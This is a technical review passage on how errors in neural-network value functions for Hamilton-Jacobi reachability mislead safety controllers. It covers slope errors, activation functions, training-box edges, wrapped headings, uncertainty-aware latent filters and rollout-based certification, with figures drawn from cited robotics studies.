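The slopes include the time derivative. The sum in brackets is the error in the Sobolev norm W^{1,∞}, which accounts for both a function and its first derivatives. The constant is C = 2 max{1, T, Tβ(1 + R)}, where T is the horizon, β(1 + |x|) is the maximum speed of the state x, and R is the radius of a ball that no trajectory can leave. R grows exponentially with T. In the example with the dip, C is about 11.

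The proof first shows that the induced controller is exactly optimal for a problem whose running cost differs from the true one by the residual. If the residual is at most δ₁ in size and the terminal error is at most δ₂, the loss is at most 2Tδ₁ + 2δ₂. The proof then uses the limit on speed to bound the residual in terms of the slope errors.

The theorem assumes a single controller with no disturbance, and a cost that adds up over time plus a final cost. The dynamics and costs must not change abruptly with the state, the inputs must be bounded, and the controller must produce a unique trajectory from each starting state. The approximate value function can have only certain kinds of kink. A network with sine activations has none, but a ReLU network could have a saddle-shaped kink, which the theorem excludes.

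The theorem does not apply directly to reachability, because reachability uses the smallest margin along the trajectory instead of a sum and usually includes a disturbance. The closest equivalent is the bound from the previous subsection, with V_θ ≤ l and r ≤ δ.

If V has a crease, the theorem's bound also cannot be small for a smooth network. Where the true slope jumps from −a to a, the network's continuous slope must be wrong by at least a somewhere nearby. Near the head-on line in Dubins3D, a is about 0.39. The controller may still do well there, because a small slope error is sufficient for good control but not necessary.

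### Flat regions and switching surfaces

Where V does not depend on the inputs' immediate effect, the true projection is zero, so the error alone determines the sign of the learned one. This happens when the braking car is moving away from the wall, because its value is then just its position. Suppose the learned value is V − 0.05v, which is off by at most 0.05 at speeds up to 1. Its slope in v is −0.05 while the car moves away, so the controller turns the car around and accelerates it towards the wall until the true slope, |v|, cancels the error at v = −0.05. The car then rolls into the wall at that speed. The wrong command is harmless at first, because the car could still stop in time, and leads to a collision only because the controller repeats it.

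Teoh and colleagues encountered flat regions of the value function when the pursuer was far from the evader, where a turn hardly changes the smallest distance that the pursuer can force within the horizon. They therefore made the pursuer switch to a second learned value function, which rewards staying close to the evader, when its projection is close to zero. In tests with two TurtleBots (small wheeled robots) that started far apart, the MADR pursuer took 84 seconds on average to catch an evader controlled by the grid solution. With the switch it took 37 seconds, close to the grid pursuer's 31. The averages cover only six starting positions.

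The correct command also changes sign at some states, which form a switching surface. At a valley of V, such as the head-on line in Dubins3D, the controller steers away from the surface on both sides, and a small error in the surface's learned position does little harm. If the learned valley is off by 0.05 radians, a car between the true and learned valleys turns the worse way but loses at most about 4 cm of clearance.

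A valley becomes more dangerous when the network rounds it, because a small error can then reverse the slope near the bottom. If φ is the car's angle from the head-on line, an added ripple of 0.001 cos(100φ) is one millimetre high and has a crest on the line. Its slope never exceeds 0.1, so it cannot reverse the true slopes of 0.39. But if the network has rounded the valley over 0.1 radians, as in the earlier example, the slope is below 0.04 within 0.01 radians of the line. The same ripple then creates a crest there, and the controller holds the car on course for the centre of the disc.

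*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) reports that a pre-trained DeepReach network for Air3D becomes less accurate at a relative heading of π, where the vehicles face each other. The paper shows errors in the value, not in the commands. One possible cause is that the network would have to represent a switching surface accurately there, because the evader's left and right turns are equally good when the pursuer is also straight ahead. Another is that π and −π are the same heading but very different inputs to a network that takes the plain angle.

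At a ridge of V, the controller pushes the state towards the ridge from both sides and then switches rapidly between its limits. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* gives the example of a quadrotor on the centreline of a narrow gate, which may alternate between maximum and minimum thrust. This is inefficient, but the average command is right. A false ridge causes the same switching in the wrong place, so whether the controller is working cannot be judged from rapid switching alone.

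### Activation functions and trained controllers

The choice of activation function directly affects the slopes. Bansal and Tomlin trained Air3D networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units in place of sine units, using five random starts for each. The mean squared errors were about ten times as high as with sine units, and the ReLU network learned a value function of the wrong shape. Bansal and Tomlin attribute this to poor slopes, which distort the residual and therefore the learned values. Tanh and sigmoid are also smooth, so smoothness alone is evidently not enough for accurate results. They measured values and volumes, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about slopes and commands.

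*A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) examined the slopes of networks that predict a robot arm's distance from a collision. The ReLU network's slopes changed in steps and had sharp spikes. SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, reduced the variation in slope between neighbouring points on a trajectory. According to the paper, a smooth activation does not guarantee that the motion planner's optimisation will converge.

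Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, mixed sine and ReLU layers. They argue that sine units represent slopes better but make the network harder to train. On Air3D, networks with more sine layers were generally more accurate. On the nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, they ran rollouts from 100,000 random states for each network and counted every disagreement between label and outcome as a violation. The all-sine network had violations at 19.0% of states and the all-ReLU network at 23.5%, a much smaller gap than on Air3D. A mixed network had 18.97%, but with only one result per network, its small lead over the all-sine network isn't evidence that it is more accurate.

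The violation rate also doesn't distinguish unsafe states labelled safe from safe states labelled unsafe. The network with the highest rate, 27.6%, was a deeper mixture, and every state that crashed had a learned value of −0.085 or lower. None of the states it labelled safe crashed, so all its violations were states labelled unsafe that survived. The all-sine network labelled a state safe with a learned value of 0.55, and that state crashed.

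Teoh and colleagues tested controllers more directly in their Dubins chase. They took 100 starting states where the grid solution gives a true value between 0 and 0.1, so the evader can only just escape, and used the grid solution to control the pursuer. The evader was caught from 10% of these states when the grid solution controlled it, 17% with MADR and 71% with plain DeepReach. The result shows how many savable states a controller can lose near the boundary, but it does not separate errors in slope from larger errors in value, because this DeepReach network also missed many of the unsafe states.

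The ripples in the braking example are invented, but *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* found severe ones in a trained network. The task was to fly a quadrotor with 13 state variables through a gate one metre square while keeping within speed limits. The rippled network had sine units and was trained on both the equation and labels from model predictive control. The paper compares it with a new method that uses ReLU networks:

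| Share of states (%) | Sine network | Gradient-free method |
|---|---|---|
| Survive under the method's own controller | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 4.82 ± 0.11 |
| Labelled safe | 2.06 ± 0.90 | 3.73 ± 0.17 |
| Labelled safe, among those that crash | 1.95 ± 0.80 | 0.14 ± 0.03 |
| Labelled unsafe, among those that survive | 78.4 ± 14.0 | 20.4 ± 1.4 |

From most random starting states, no controller can keep the quadrotor safe, because gravity soon pulls it past its vertical speed limit. One controller succeeded from 4.82% of the starting states, so at least that share can be kept safe. The sine network's controller therefore failed from at least 87% of the states that can be kept safe. More than 90% of the states that the sine network labelled safe ended in a crash under its own controller.

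The paper attributes the ripples, which appear where the safety boundary has sharp corners, to the sine units. It shows the ripples in plots of the value function but does not measure how often they reverse a control command. The two methods also differ in many ways besides the activation function.

Steep gradients can cause errors in grid solutions too. The paper tested a four-dimensional game in which a person tries to collide with a vehicle that can change speed but turns more slowly. Out of 20,000 rollouts, 1,569 failed from states that the grid solution labelled safe, compared with 206 for the gradient-free method. The paper attributes the difference to numerical artefacts from sharp gradients in the grid solution.

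### Comparing values at simulated next states

The gradient-free method finds the sign of each projection without differentiating the network. For each input, it simulates one time step twice, once with the input at its upper limit and once at its lower limit, while holding the other inputs at a baseline. It then compares the learned values of the two resulting states:

V_θ(next state, upper limit) − V_θ(next state, lower limit) ≈ Δt · Cⱼ · (upper limit − lower limit)

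The better limit becomes a training label for a separate control network. With m control inputs and k disturbance inputs, the comparison takes 2(m + k) evaluations of the value network per state. It uses no gradients, so ordinary ReLU networks are sufficient.

The comparison removes the trap for the braking car at v = −1. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the two possible next velocities are −0.95 and −1.05. Their true values differ by about 0.1, and the ripple can change this difference by at most 0.02, so the comparison still selects braking. In general, if the learned value is within e of the truth, the comparison can give the wrong input only when the true difference is less than 2e. An accurate value is therefore enough for good commands, as long as the choice of input changes the true value enough within one step.

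A shorter time step weakens this protection, because the true difference shrinks with Δt while the value error does not. With the same ripple and a time step of 0.005 seconds, the true difference at v = −1 is about 0.01 and the ripple can change it by up to 0.017. Some comparisons then favour accelerating. The paper warns of this effect and tested several time steps on a ten-dimensional problem called Narrow Passage, in which two cars must pass a stranded vehicle within 8 seconds:

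| Time step (s) | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 82.0 | 99.7 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 78.8 |

The shortest and longest steps did worst. The paper's second explanation for the drop at 0.025 seconds is that more steps allow more error to build up through the targets. A 0.3-second step is too long for the approximation behind the comparison. The dip at 0.075 and 0.1 seconds has no obvious explanation and may be variation between training runs.

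The method needs extra rules in flat regions, where an input's lower and upper limits score about the same. In a version that also checks the margin between time steps, the two scores are exactly equal when the machine is already moving away from danger. The basic rule then always picks the lower limit, which biases the controller. The paper breaks these ties by comparing only the learned values of the next states. It also gives less weight to training labels from states where the comparison is nearly even. To reduce rapid switching, it offers a variant that tries the midpoint of each input's range as well as the two limits.

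It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding gradients. On Narrow Passage, the full method succeeded from 99.7% of the tested starts, and the sine network from 2.5%. Replacing the comparisons with policy-gradient training, which adjusts the control network by following gradients of simulated outcomes, lowered the full method's success to between 81% and 92%. Keeping the comparisons but using one network for the whole horizon, instead of one for each time window, lowered it to 9.3%. On this problem, the time windows therefore mattered much more than how commands were chosen.

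The gradient-free method also had little advantage on the 40-dimensional system with a known solution, which has a smoother value function. There the sine network labelled 2.6% of the failing states as successes, only slightly more than the gradient-free method did, and its mean squared error was 0.007, compared with 0.006 for the gradient-free method.

Comparing next states does not help if the value is wrong over a region wider than one step. For example, the braking car's ripple could be 0.1 sin(20v), which is ten times as high and ten times as wide as before. The slopes near v = −1 are unchanged, but a time step of 0.05 seconds is too short to reach past a crest. The ripple can change the comparison by 0.17, more than the true difference of 0.1, so the car gets stuck again.

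The comparison also considers only extreme inputs. In continuous time, rapid switching between the limits can imitate any input in between, but with a finite time step it cannot do so exactly. The paper gives the example of a machine on a narrow mountain ridge, where a single step at either limit would send it over the side. For a system without a disturbance, this restriction can make the computed value too low but not too high, because it removes some of the controller's options. The paper proves that the gap vanishes as the time step goes to zero, but errors in the learned value most easily reverse a command when steps are short.

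## Errors at and beyond the edge of the sampled region

Training covers only a limited region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The machine's trajectories can leave this box, its heading can jump from one end of the range to the other, and the samples inside can be too sparse. If a network also replaces the equations of motion, its training data may contain no dangerous states. Any of these problems can produce a wrong value at a state well inside the box.

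### Trajectories that leave the box

The value at a state depends on everywhere its trajectory goes, but DeepReach checks the equation only at points inside the sampled region. If the best trajectory leaves that region, training does not determine the values outside it.

Suppose a cart without brakes rolls at 1 unit per second towards a wall at x = 1.4, so that l = 1.4 − x. The training box runs from x = 0 to x = 1, and the wall is just outside it. The true value is V = 1.4 − x − τ. With one second to go, the cart crashes from every position at or beyond x = 0.4. But another function also satisfies the equation throughout the box:

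W = max(1.4 − x − τ, 0.4)

W equals the margin at τ = 0 and never exceeds it inside the box. It depends only on x + τ, so it stays constant as the cart moves and the differential branch is zero. A network that learned W would have zero residual at every sample, yet it would label every state in the box safe, including the 60% from which the cart hits the wall within a second. The earlier bound V_θ ≤ V + δτ does not exclude W, because the bound requires the equation to hold along the whole trajectory and W breaks it beyond x = 1, the only region where it fails and one with no samples.

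A function can also err in the opposite direction and label many safe states unsafe. For example, one that falls a hundred times too fast once x + τ passes 1 satisfies the equation in the box equally well. Both errors affect only states from which the cart can leave the box within the horizon.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, found a case of this in a simulated rocket landing. The rocket's six state variables are two position coordinates, two velocity components, a heading and an angular velocity. It has to reach a landing zone, so the backward reachable tube is the safe set here. They ran rollouts under the network's own controller and retrained the network to predict the outcomes. The volume they could certify as at least 99.99% safe then grew by 9.58%, from 0.334 to 0.366. Most of the gain was in the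 lower left of the state space, and the trajectories starting there exited the training box at its lower edge.

The error in that region was apparently cautious, since the original network's certified set had left out states from which the rocket does reach the zone. Lin and Bansal do not report how many of these states had a learned value of the wrong sign. Some of the gain may also come from removing a few large optimistic errors, which relaxes the threshold for the whole state space. Their retraining gave optimistic errors a thousand times the weight of cautious ones.

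The definition of the landing zone may explain how a rocket can leave the box and still succeed. The zone includes all states with |p_x| < 20 and p_y < 20. It has no lower limit on height, so no finite box can contain it. A rocket that drops below the box and then moves sideways into the zone counts as having landed.

According to Lin and Bansal, the controller worked well even where the learned values were wrong, because those values were still in the right order. They add that grid methods have the same problem, because any method that works backwards from later values needs values beyond the edge.

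### How grid solvers treat the edge

To estimate the slope at an edge node, a grid solver needs a neighbour that does not exist. It therefore adds ghost nodes outside the grid. Mitchell's manual for his solver, *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods version 1.0*, offers four ways to fill them: copying values from the opposite end of the axis, setting a fixed value, setting a fixed slope, or extrapolating away from zero. The last of these is the choice in all the manual's examples where the axis does not wrap around:

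ghost value = V_edge + sign(V_edge) · |V_edge − V_inner|

where V_inner is the value one node further in. A positive edge value gets a larger ghost value and a negative one a smaller ghost value, so the ghost nodes never create a false boundary between safe and unsafe states outside the grid. The manual says that this makes the computation more stable.

For the cart, this rule gives the wrong answer. With nodes 0.1 apart, the edge value starts at 0.4 and the inner value at 0.5. The ghost value is then 0.5, as if the cart became safer after leaving the box. The edge node stays at 0.4, and the solver arrives at W, the same false solution as before.

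Weekly and Bayen's solver instead extends the values in a straight line. For the cart, this gives a ghost value of 0.3 and the correct solution, but it would be too pessimistic if the true value levelled off just beyond the edge. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, a widely used package that extrapolates away from zero by default. The choice of extrapolation visibly changed the result in a four-dimensional problem where the capture set touches the edge of the grid, but it did not matter in Air3D, where the target is well inside the grid.

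Mitchell (2007), in *The Flexible, Extensible and Efficient Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, calls the edge conditions artificial and gives the usual advice, which is to choose a domain large enough that the zero level set stays away from the edge. Bansal and colleagues likewise say the grid should enclose both the target and the reachable tube. This works because every state on the way to an unavoidable failure is itself unsafe. If the domain contains the whole unsafe set, such a trajectory reaches the failure set without leaving the domain.

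A larger training box should help a network for the same reason, but it spreads the samples more thinly. Making every side 20% longer multiplies the volume by 1.7 in three dimensions and by 5.2 in nine.

### What a network returns outside the box

A network returns a number for any input, including states beyond the ghost nodes, where a grid has no values. Far from the training data, that number depends partly on the activation function.

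Along any straight line out of the box, a ReLU network eventually reaches its last linear piece, and its slope is constant from there on. Suppose such a network has learned the braking car's value accurately up to a speed of 2 and keeps the slope it had there. At higher speeds, the network's stopping distance is 2|v| − 2 instead of v²/2. At speed 3, this gives 4 units instead of 4.5, so a car 4.2 units from the wall has a learned value of 0.2, although its true value is −0.3. Because the true stopping distance curves upward, the network underestimates it at every speed above 2.

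Each unit in the last hidden layer of a sine network returns a number between −1 and 1, so the network's output stays within a fixed bound set by the last layer's weights. The output also nearly repeats along any straight line, because every unit in the first layer is periodic along that line and the units together return arbitrarily close to their earlier values again and again. If the network is positive somewhere in the box, it is therefore also positive at points far outside.

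A single sine unit can show the effect. The function 1 − cos v matches the stopping distance v²/2 to within about 0.04 up to a speed of 1. At a speed of 2π, the function returns to zero, which would mean the car could stop instantly, but the true stopping distance is almost 20 units.

In ExactBC, the learned value is l + τ · N_θ, where l is the margin. If N_θ is a sine network whose output is at least −B, every state with l > τB is labeled "safe". Far from a single obstacle, that label is usually right. But the margin often ignores speed. A car approaching a wall at ten times the highest training speed has the same margin as a slow car at the same position, so the margin does not lower the fast car's value.

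Neither kind of network defaults to "unsafe" outside its data, because the loss has no term for those states. An engineer who wants that default has to build it in, for example by adding the outside of the box to the failure set. The cart's false solution would then no longer satisfy the equation. But a state would also count as unsafe if its only escape led out of the box, which would rule out the rocket trajectories that left the box and still reached the landing zone.

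### Angles that wrap around

Headings of −π and π are the same direction. On a grid, the user declares the heading axis periodic, and the solver fills the ghost nodes at one end with values from the other. Weekly and Bayen divide the range by the number of nodes to get the spacing, so the two ends share one node instead of having one each.

A network that takes the heading as a plain number has no such link, and the usual loss does not make its outputs at −π and π agree. For example, a Dubins3D car at p_x = 0.5 and p_y = −0.1 with a heading of 3.0 radians is driving almost straight at the disc. The centre is slightly to its right, so it should turn left. At 1.1 rad/s, its heading reaches π after 0.13 seconds and continues from −π. During training, however, the network treats headings just above π as outside the box, so the value at the starting state depends on extrapolation, as it did for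 the cart. In a rollout that wraps the heading back to −π, the learned value can also jump at that moment, and the command can change with it.

The remedy is to give the network cos θ and sin θ instead of θ. Both ends of the range then produce the same pair of inputs, (−1, 0), so the values and slopes agree for any weights. The controller still gets its slope in θ from the chain rule:

∂V_θ/∂θ = −sin θ · ∂V_θ/∂(cos θ) + cos θ · ∂V_θ/∂(sin θ)

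Periodic inputs do not help with creases. A car directly to the right of the disc and heading for its centre is on the crease described earlier, at a heading of π. A network that takes the heading as a plain number could represent the two sides of this crease separately, because they lie at opposite ends of its input range. A smooth network with periodic inputs has to round the crease off, as it does at any other heading.

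There is little direct evidence on how much periodic inputs help. In Lin and Bansal's 2022 work on Dubins3D, the errors of an under-trained network clustered near a heading of π, and a later network that accounted for the periodic heading was much more accurate. But it also trained for 100,000 epochs instead of 8,000, so the longer training may explain most of the improvement.

### Thin samples inside the box

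Even a trajectory that stays in the box can pass through parts of it that training hardly covered. One way to picture the coverage is to ask how many points per axis a regular grid with the same number of points would have. DeepReach draws about 65,000 states per iteration. In three dimensions, that corresponds to the cube root of 65,000, or about 40 points per axis. In nine dimensions, it is the ninth root, or 3.4. Each iteration draws new states, so 100,000 iterations use 6.5 billion in total:

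| State variables | Points per axis, one iteration | Points per axis, 100,000 iterations | Share of the box within 5% of its width from an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 1,870 | 27% |
| 6 | 6.3 | 43 | 47% |
| 9 | 3.4 | 12 | 61% |
| 13 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 75% |

The last column shows that most of the volume of a high-dimensional box lies near its boundary, so trajectories that leave the box are likely to matter more as the number of dimensions grows.

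These figures overstate how even the coverage is. If a grid has as many cells as there are random points, about 37% of the cells are empty. Training also extends the horizon gradually, so only some of the 6.5 billion samples test the equation at or near the full horizon.

A network with 12 points per axis can be far more accurate than a grid with 12 nodes per axis. The solver's error depends directly on the spacing of its nodes, whereas each training sample adjusts network weights that affect the whole box. If V has a simple structure, samples in one place also improve the fit elsewhere. For example, DeepReach's mean squared error was almost the same on Air6D as on Air3D, even though the number of points per axis over a full training run drops from 1,870 on Air3D to 43 on Air6D. The sample count is therefore little help in predicting the typical error, but it does indicate how much of the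 box the network has to fill in by generalizing.

Lin and Bansal's 2022 results suggest that accuracy falls with dimension. Correcting the threshold with rollouts, as described earlier, removed 26% of the learned safe set for three cars with nine state variables in total, compared with 0% and 10% for two versions of Dubins3D. But the size of the correction depends on the worst failure the rollouts found, and the three-car problem is also harder in other ways. In the 2023 paper, retraining on rollouts changed the learned set most where one car was between the other two. Lin and Bansal suggest that safety is harder to model there. Such arrangements are also likely to be rare among random samples.

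In reinforcement learning, the choice of starting states adds another bias. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* that standard training minimizes the average cost over sampled starting states. A controller can score well and still fail in rarely sampled regions where a better controller would stay safe. In their driving example, sampling weather conditions uniformly leads to worse performance in snowstorms than on sunny days, because driving on ice takes longer to learn.

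Training on the worst case instead can fail because an adversary free to choose any starting condition can pick a storm and a speed at which no controller could avoid a crash. Every controller then scores equally badly, so training makes no progress. To avoid this, So and colleagues estimate which conditions are survivable while they train the controller. As with the earlier rollout tests, only a success is conclusive. Their method trains more often on conditions that it has not yet solved and on solved ones where the controller has since got worse. On difficult starting conditions in simulated control tasks, it covered over 50% more than the best existing method. This is evidence about survivable states that controllers fail to save, not about doomed states that a network labels safe.

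### Data that never covered the danger

So far, the equations of motion have been correct, and only the value function has been uncertain. For some robots, no such equations are available, and the controller relies on a world model, a network trained on recorded data. The network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this list changes after each action. Reinforcement learning then computes a safety value from the predicted trajectories.

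In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car in an area with two forbidden regions, but the data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict a drive into that region, the imagined car reappeared in a safe place. The imagined trajectory contained no failure, so its states got high safety values. Solving for the value more accurately would not fix this, because the value is correct for the imagined car.

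Their remedy, UNISafe, adds a measure of the model's uncertainty. For the car, ten additional networks each predict the next latent state as a mean and a spread. UNISafe combines the ten predictions into one distribution, measures its entropy (how spread out it is), and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Noise that all ten networks predict cancels out, so the result u is large only if they disagree. Transitions with u above a threshold ε count as failures:

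new margin = min { l, κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The safety value then drops not only at unfamiliar transitions but also at states from which the car cannot avoid them. "Unsafe" becomes the default wherever the networks disagree enough.

To set ε, Seo and colleagues used 500 recorded trajectories held out of training. For each one, they found the level of u that 95% of its transitions stay below, then set ε so that about 95% of the trajectories have a level no higher than ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee that unfamiliar transitions will exceed ε.

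The paper compares its learned value with a grid solution for a Dubins car that drives at 1 m/s around a disc of radius 0.5 m. The training data consisted of 1,000 trajectories that never entered the unsafe set and 50 random ones, some of which did. The learned value labelled 30% of the truly unsafe states safe without the uncertainty signal and 5% with it. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the signal also raised the false-unsafe rate from about 2% to 7%.

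The signal made little difference to the controller's success rate over all safe starting states, where 97% of rollouts succeeded with it and 98% without. But on 181 difficult starts with the car pointing at the disc, it raised the success rate from 63% to 82%.

The benefit depends on what the data leave out. Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of random trajectories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that get the right label, so guessing scores 0.50:

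| Random trajectories | Unsafe states in the data | Balanced accuracy without the signal | Balanced accuracy with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 or more random trajectories, the signal no longer improved the labels. Collecting more examples of unsafe states worked at least as well, but doing so on a real robot means causing more failures.

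In a separate test, the data contained no failures. The method labelled 4.9% of unsafe states safe with the calibrated threshold and 56% with the threshold raised by 0.3. Another method, which checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar, labelled 44% of unsafe states safe. A predicted state in which the car reappears in a safe place looks familiar, so the check must also include the action that led there.

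The signal also doesn't indicate whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous. In the test with the disc, the car could escape by leaving the region the data covered. States outside that region were safe but highly uncertain, so Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty there. The 5% false-safe rate therefore comes from a test that relied on position information a robot with only a camera would not have.

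A real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. With UNISafe as the filter, 8% of the replays still ended in failure, compared with 82% for the same kind of filter without the uncertainty signal. The test had no ground truth for the value function, so it could not measure how many states were mislabeled.

UNISafe can still miss errors on familiar data. If the world model is wrong about a common transition, the ten networks can all make the same wrong prediction, because they learn from the world model's latent states. The networks are also separate from the world model, so their disagreement may not reflect its uncertainty. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar and safe state. If it does not, they propose stopping the robot and asking for help when even the backup action's uncertainty is above the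 threshold. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when the target block had a different colour, and it stopped the robot when the images differed greatly from the training data.

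## What simulated runs show about rare large errors and late interventions

Most systems that need a neural approximation have too many state variables to check it against a grid solution. Simulated runs work in any number of dimensions. They can reveal individual states where the network is badly wrong and what happens when a machine relies on the learned value as it moves.

### The highest learned value of a failing state

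In their 2022 paper, Lin and Bansal condense the rollouts into one number, δ, which is the highest learned value of any state from which the induced controller fails:

δ = max { V_θ(x, T) : J_θ(x) ≤ 0 }

Here T is the full horizon and J_θ(x) is the smallest margin along the rollout from x. This δ is a level of the learned value and is unrelated to the residual bound called δ earlier. By definition, every state with a learned value above δ survives its rollout. Their systems have no disturbance, so survival proves that the state is savable. δ is therefore the lowest threshold for "safe" that admits no state whose rollout fails.

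Finding δ exactly would take a rollout from every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it from samples. The first round draws N states from the whole box and sets the threshold to the highest learned value among those that fail. Each later round draws N new states above the current threshold and raises it if any fail. The search ends after the first round without failures, usually within three or four rounds. With N = 75,683, at most one in a thousand of the states above the final threshold is unsafe, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that this guarantee is wrong. The estimate of δ cannot be too high, but it can be too low because the samples may miss the worst failing state.

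Lin and Bansal first tried this on Dubins3D with a network they had deliberately undertrained, for 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. The result was δ = 0.3728. If the value is in metres, like the margin, the network predicted a clearance of 37 cm at a state from which the car hit the disc, whose radius is only 25 cm. The failures clustered near a heading of π, where a plain angle wraps around. The learned unsafe set almost matched the grid solution at two of the three headings they plotted. At the third it was too small, so at least some of the failures came from wrong labels and not just from wrong commands. A better controller might still have avoided the collision from the worst state, since δ counts both kinds of failure.

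A second network, with a periodic heading and 100,000 epochs of training, had δ = −0.0016. A negative δ means the network had already labelled every failing sample "unsafe", so the threshold could drop slightly below zero and enlarge the safe set.

Lin and Bansal then drew a million more states from above each threshold. For the well-trained network, 32 failed. At that rate, a round of 75,683 samples has 2.4 failures on average, and about 9% of such rounds have none. The search evidently ended on a round that had no failures by chance, and the true δ is higher than −0.0016, possibly above zero. The undertrained network had only 3 failures in a million, because its threshold was so high.

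### What one outlier costs

A single threshold for the whole box has to cover the worst region. Lin and Bansal's poster for the same work shows two headings where a low correction would be enough and one that needs a high correction. The high correction then applies everywhere.

A threshold of 0.3728 also rules out safe states. For a car driving away from the disc, the true value is its distance from the edge. If the network is accurate there, the threshold rules out every position within 62 cm of the disc's centre instead of 25 cm. That is six times the area, and none of these cars in the added ring is in danger.

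To recover some of this volume, Lin and Bansal trained a second network on a million random starts to predict the smallest margin along each rollout. They sorted the states into ten bins by this prediction and ran the search separately in each bin, which raised the certified safe volume by 35%. The guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, because every bin passes its own test. Poor predictions only put good and bad states in the same bin, which then gets a higher threshold than most of its states need.

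In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal tolerate a few failures instead. On the problem with three cars and nine state variables, they report that 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed, or about one in 5,000. When they allowed no failures, they could certify 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Lowering the level to 99.974% raised the certified volume to 81%.

They do not say that the 731 failures belong to the 81% set, but the numbers are consistent with that. At their usual confidence level, 731 failures in that many samples limit the unsafe share to about 0.0265%, and zero failures limit it to 0.001%. If the failures do belong to the 81% set, they all lie in the quarter of the state space between the two sets, where only about one state in 1,550 failed. Excluding them removes almost a third of the larger set.

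If the search allows no failures, running more rollouts shrinks the certified volume, because a larger sample finds rarer failures, some of them at higher learned values. More rollouts help when the search tolerates some failures, because they tighten the estimate of the failure rate, so the volume certified at a given level grows towards a limit.

The tolerated failures are rare only when states are sampled uniformly from the set. Real traffic visits some states more often than others, so three cars that often meet in one of the failing arrangements would crash more than once in 5,000 times.

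In a harder version of the rocket landing, the rocket had to reach the landing zone without entering no-go zones beside and below it. Even with tolerance, no threshold gave a safe set at the 99.99% level. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of its own rollouts, they could certify 19% of the state space. For the three cars, where large errors were rarer, the same retraining raised the certified volume only from 78.2% to 80%.

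### Similar volumes, different worst errors

Two networks can perform similarly on average and still differ greatly in their worst errors. On the bicycle robot described earlier, for example, ExactBC and the original DeepReach captured similar shares of the true volume (95.05% and 92.39%), but Singh and colleagues could certify 61.1% of the state space with ExactBC and only 41.4% with DeepReach.

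Over five training runs, DeepReach's certified volume had a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for ExactBC. Singh and colleagues did not map the errors, but this variation fits the earlier explanation that they occur in a few places, such as narrow gaps between obstacles, because an error in one of those places can appear in one run and not in the next.

Their other systems show the same sensitivity. On a rocket landing without no-go zones, they could certify at most 0.4% of the state space with DeepReach and 33.4% with ExactBC. On three aircraft with nine state variables, the version that learned only the difference between V and l averaged 55.1% with a standard deviation of 26.9 points, because a few of its runs had no certifiable volume.

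Large errors can also be common. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* tested networks trained on the residual alone, without gradually extending the horizon as DeepReach does. On the race car with seven state variables, their precision was 0.71, so 29% of the starts they labelled safe ended in a crash under their own controllers. DeepReach with labels from model predictive control reached a precision of 0.98. The paper's printed formula for precision divides by the number of surviving starts instead of the number labelled safe, but this is probably a misprint, because Feng and colleagues found that a similar network labelled almost everything on this car safe.

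On the simple vertical drone, the networks trained on the residual alone averaged an overlap of 0.83 between the predicted and actual safe sets, with a standard deviation of 0.28 over three runs. Two runs near 0.99 and one near 0.5 would give these figures, so an average over training runs can hide a useless network.

### How an optimistic boundary delays a safety filter

In the rollouts so far, the induced controller runs the system from the start. A safety filter takes over only at the learned boundary, so an error there can cause a crash even when the system starts with plenty of room to avoid one.

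Suppose the braking car approaches the wall from far away at a speed of 2, and the learned value is 0.1 too high. With a threshold of zero, the filter takes over at p = 1.9. The car needs 2 units to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45. The car started in a safe state, but the filter intervened too late. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter takes over at p = 2.05, and the car stops 0.05 units short of the wall.

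Even a very thin layer of false-safe states can matter here. A false-safe rate weights states by volume, but a machine heading for failure has to cross the boundary somewhere. If the layer covers a tenth of the boundary, it can affect a tenth of the crossings, however little volume it has.

### Collisions from safe starts

Givens and colleagues tested four networks as filters with a threshold of zero. The evader flies straight until V_θ ≤ 0, and then the induced controller steers. On Air3D and Air6D, they used the ground truth to select only starts from which the evader can escape. They tested each training run on 400 of these starts, the same for every method. That gives 2,000 simulated runs per method and adversary on Air3D, which had five training runs, and 1,200 on Air6D, which had three.

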